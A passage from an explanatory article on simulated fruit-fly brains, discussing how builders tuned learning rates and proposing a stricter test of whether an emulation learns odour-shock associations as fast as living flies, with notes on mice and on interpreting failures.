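Even the best simulated flies aren't yet a fair test of learning ability, because their builders chose how fast they learn. Asis set the learning rate after a pilot run. In the experiment by Minnick and colleagues, all the flies still reached the odour after training at one learning rate, but all avoided it when trained at three times that rate.

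In a stronger test, the builders would set the emulation's learning rules and their speed from measurements of living synapses, and deliver punishment through simulated senses. They could then make no further changes. They would teach the emulation something they had not used to build it, and compare how many attempts it and living animals needed to learn it.

Flies provide several suitable tasks. In a standard experiment, flies smell an odour for one minute while receiving 12 electric shocks, and most avoid that odour afterwards. They also learn to avoid a second odour that predicts the first, even though the second was never paired with a shock. An emulation that learned both associations at a fly's normal speed, without further adjustment, would be strong evidence that flies need no exotic process for this kind of learning.

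Researchers would need to agree on such criteria in advance. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

Even if the experiment succeeded with a fly, the mammalian cortex might work differently. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly, and learns much more varied skills. An emulated mouse that learned as quickly as a real one would be much stronger evidence, especially if it were affordable to run.

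A failure would be harder to interpret. The simulated flies have already failed because of a missing electrical connection, neurons with the wrong effect and synapses of the wrong strength, all of which a computer can easily represent. An emulation that learned too slowly would probably have similar faults. Researchers would have reason to suspect exotic physics if they had measured and included all the known processes and the emulation still needed far more attempts to learn than the animal did.
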